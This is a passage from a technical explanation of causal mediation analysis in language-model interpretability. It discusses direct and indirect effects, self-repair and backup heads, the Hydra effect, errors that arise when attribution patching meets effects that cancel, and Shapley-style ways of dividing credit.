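The experiment in which a model described photographs is a real example of this interaction. The score was about 0.8 when both the request and the answer had access to the image, 0.4 when only the request did, and zero when only the answer did. If the score with no access is also zero, the image's pure direct effect is zero and its total direct effect is 0.4. The interaction, which appears only when both routes are open, is then 0.4, or half of the total effect.

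### The distributivity study

The direct and indirect effects in Vig and colleagues' study of gender bias are both pure effects. Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* that the two are therefore guaranteed to sum to the total effect only in a linear model.

Ban and colleagues studied whether models distinguish sentences like "Mia and Lin laughed", which implies that Mia laughed, from sentences like "Mia and Lin pushed a rock", which may describe a joint effort. They tested six models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 164 sentence pairs of each kind. The models almost always answered that the second sentence followed from the first, so the researchers couldn't use accuracy to tell whether the models made the distinction. They instead measured the odds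 of the opposite answer and how much swapping the verb phrase changed those odds.

With *y* for the odds, they defined the effects as

TE = log(y_new / y_old)

NDE = log(y_mixed / y_old)

NIE = log(y_new / y_mixed)

where y_mixed comes from a run with the new verb phrase but with the mediating neurons held at their old values. The odds y_mixed cancel when the direct and indirect effects are added, so the sum is exact. The logarithm turns ratios into differences, but the parts add up because the indirect effect is the total version. Subtracting plain odds in the same order would also work.

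Even when one mediator's direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect, that sum does not determine how to divide the credit among several mediators. In DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, the average total effect was 0.86, and a single neuron had an indirect effect of 0.67. The remaining 0.18 (calculated before rounding) is the effect of the new verb phrase with that neuron frozen. The other neurons together could still account for more than 0.18, because if two neurons are both needed for an effect, freezing either one removes it, and each gets full credit.

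### Later layers that offset a removal

Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that backup heads in GPT-2 small take over when an experimenter removes the name movers. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation when they removed whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. In their experiment, the cause is one layer's output at the last token, and the mediators are the later layers. "Direct effect" here means what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer, not what a pivot reads from a source.

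One experiment used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. To measure a layer's total effect, the researchers replaced its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and let the change affect later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large because later layers also lose an input.

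In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. This kind of compensation is called the "Hydra effect", after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer's logit down, did so less after the removal. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the removed layer's direct effect and the later response explained 92% of the variance. Wang and colleagues had suspected that such backups come from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without it.

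McGrath and colleagues describe two simple mechanisms that could hide a component's effect. Suppose a component adds 1 to a logit. Under *erasure*, a later component subtracts whatever the first one added, so the logit is 0 before and after the first is removed. Under *self-repair*, the later component adds nothing while the first is intact and adds 1 when it is removed, so the logit stays at 1. In both cases, removing the first component has a direct effect of −1 and an indirect effect of +1, for a total effect of 0. A small total effect can therefore hide large direct and indirect effects even when they add up exactly to the total.

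Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work from whole layers to single attention heads and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right word's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. In the main measurements, which covered a million tokens of text with Pythia-1B, many heads in later layers had partial self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the self-repair was larger than the head's contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Other model families also showed self-repair.

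Part of this repair needs no later component at all. Before producing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, S. If removing a head shrinks the stream, the division enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it, the change is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where S′ is the size after removal and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and removal shrinks the stream by enough to make S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale has offset more than half of the loss. Across many layers, Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

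They traced another part to individual MLP neurons. If a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7*x* in response, the net contribution is 0.3*x*. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

### Do the backups switch on?

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Research from 2026 contradicts this view and also includes competing accounts of how backups behave.

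In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating parts do not react to damage. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements as true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. They changed this signal in steps instead of deleting it, going from its normal strength (+1) through zero to the value for the opposite verdict (−1), and measured each later component's contribution at every step.

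A backup that switches on after a failure should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Most components instead followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, meaning that they opposed the main signal, but less so as it weakened. Lines fitted at +1, 0 and −1 also explained 65–91% of the variance in the contributions at +½ and −½, depending on the model. Rescaling of the residual stream accounted for at most 4.5% of the response. That figure is hard to compare with Rushing and Nanda's 30% because the denominators and interventions differ.

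On this account, self-repair is an indirect path with a negative effect, and it operates even in the undamaged model. However, Ahmad and colleagues tested only one kind of question at one token position, and they chose components whose output directions corresponded to words for truth or falsity. The proportion of opposing components may differ for other questions, token positions or choices of component.

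*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes backup heads as dormant until a failure occurs. It revisits the GPT-2 small circuit for the "Mary and John" task. Removing the circuit's three main name-mover heads changed the average gap between the two names' logits, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. The gap also shrank sharply when the researchers removed the main heads but froze the backups at their ordinary outputs, so the change in the backups' behavior accounted for much of the repair.

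Joint damage can exceed the sum of the separate effects when one component always opposes another, so the factor of 1.9 does not prove that a backup switches on. In Rushing and Nanda's example with *x* = 1, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.3, and removing the opposing neuron alone raises it by 0.7. The separate effects sum to a rise of 0.4, yet removing both lowers the logit by 0.3. Every part of this network is linear. The effects fail to add because the neuron gets its input from the head, so removing the head also changes the neuron's output.

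Changing the signal in steps distinguishes these explanations better. When Ahmad and colleagues did this on the names task, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed a straight line with a negative slope. That supports standing opposition for those seven, but the rest may involve other mechanisms.

The size of the disturbance does not seem to explain the compensation. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers. Removing these matched sets did not expose the known backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) similarly reports that, in a vision model that combines attention with another architecture, compensation depends on what a block computes, not on the size of the change.

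### Effects that cancel

Opposite effects also make fast approximations less reliable. Patching every neuron state of a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model one at a time, on a text of 1,024 tokens, would take 2.7 billion runs. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying each state's change by the gradient of the outcome.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, can miss important components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of +1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is 90% too low.

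They looked for such cases in Pythia-12B by giving it a prompt that names the city Barcelona and asks for its country, then patching in neuron states from a prompt about Beijing. For three neurons that the fast method had badly underrated, the ratio of direct to total effect was 12.2, 5.35 and 0. The ratio of 12.2 means the indirect effect must have been at least 11.2 times as large as the total effect, and opposite in direction to the direct effect. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect routes. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77.

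Ratios like these make it meaningless to report the direct "share" of an effect. They can occur without any interaction, since +10 and −9 add up to exactly +1.

Kramár and colleagues reduce the cancellation between direct and indirect effects by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one extra backward pass per layer. The method helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because a component's effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

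### Reporting both decompositions

With fixed text, a researcher can measure all four outcomes for a source and a pivot using an ordinary run, a run with a whole-prefix mask, and two more computations of the pivot's own states, one for each mixed combination. The ordinary run can be reused for every source. The four outcomes give both decompositions and the interaction, so readers can see whether the choice of baseline matters. The knockouts with irrelevant images did not measure the outcome under the mask that blocks the question but not the pivot, so a researcher cannot compute the interaction from them.

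*Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) proposes testing whether the interaction differs from zero and using a simpler decomposition if it does not. The test can mislead when the result is an average over many texts. If either route alone is enough in half of the texts and both are needed in the other half, the interactions of −1 and +1 average to zero. The average pure and total direct effects are then both 0.5, so the model looks linear on average even though it is not linear on any single text.

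A smaller intervention can also reduce the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction in activation patching scales with the distance between the original and patched states, and is negligible where the model is nearly linear between them. But making a small change to a hidden state does not measure the effect of removing the source altogether.

### Cutting routes together

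*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) makes the general point that patching one site at a time usually cannot reveal an interaction between two heads, and that detecting one requires intervening on both at once.

Gong and colleagues do this by removing a known set of components and measuring how much more each remaining component matters afterward. Their score for a candidate is the size of its effect with the set removed, minus its size in the intact model. For the three name movers, the other 141 heads need 284 evaluations: two for each candidate and two that all of them share. The change in a candidate's effect combines its interactions with every subset of the removed heads, so the researchers do not have to test the subsets separately. Ranking heads by this score separated the known backups from other heads much better than the best method based on the intact model,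 with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 compared with 0.67. (A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.)

The method requires a good choice of which heads to remove. It also combines all the interactions into one number for each candidate, so it does not identify which of the removed heads a backup replaces.

### Averaging over orders

A third response is to consider every order in which the routes could open and to average each route's contribution. The result is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides the gains of a group among its members. With two routes, there are two orders:

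direct share = (pure direct + total direct) / 2

indirect share = (pure indirect + total indirect) / 2

The direct and indirect shares always sum to the total effect, because the contributions in each order do. Each route gets half of the interaction. In the example with the product term, the direct share is 0.4 and the indirect share is 0.5, for a total of 0.9.

Dividing the interaction equally is a convention, and it discards information. Each route gets a share of 0.5 whether either one is enough or both are needed, so the shares cannot distinguish a model that still works after losing one route from a model that fails. For someone who plans to block only the pivot, the relevant figure is the total direct effect, which is the change the block would cause.

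Calculating a Shapley value exactly requires the outcome for every combination of open and closed routes, which means 1,024 combinations for ten routes and over a billion for thirty. Researchers can sample combinations instead. Kramár and colleagues tested a method of this kind, though they did not present it as a Shapley value. It patches random subsets of components, including each with probability *p*, and compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with the average effect of those that do not.

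If components interact only in pairs, this estimate equals the component's effect when patched alone plus *p* times its interactions with all the others. Kramár and colleagues treat the interaction term as a bias. At *p* = ½, the estimate includes half of each of the component's pairwise interactions, the same share as averaging over patching orders. A small *p* keeps the model closer to normal operation but leaves out most of the interaction, while *p* = ½ replaces half of the components in every run and may push the model far from any state it would reach without patching.
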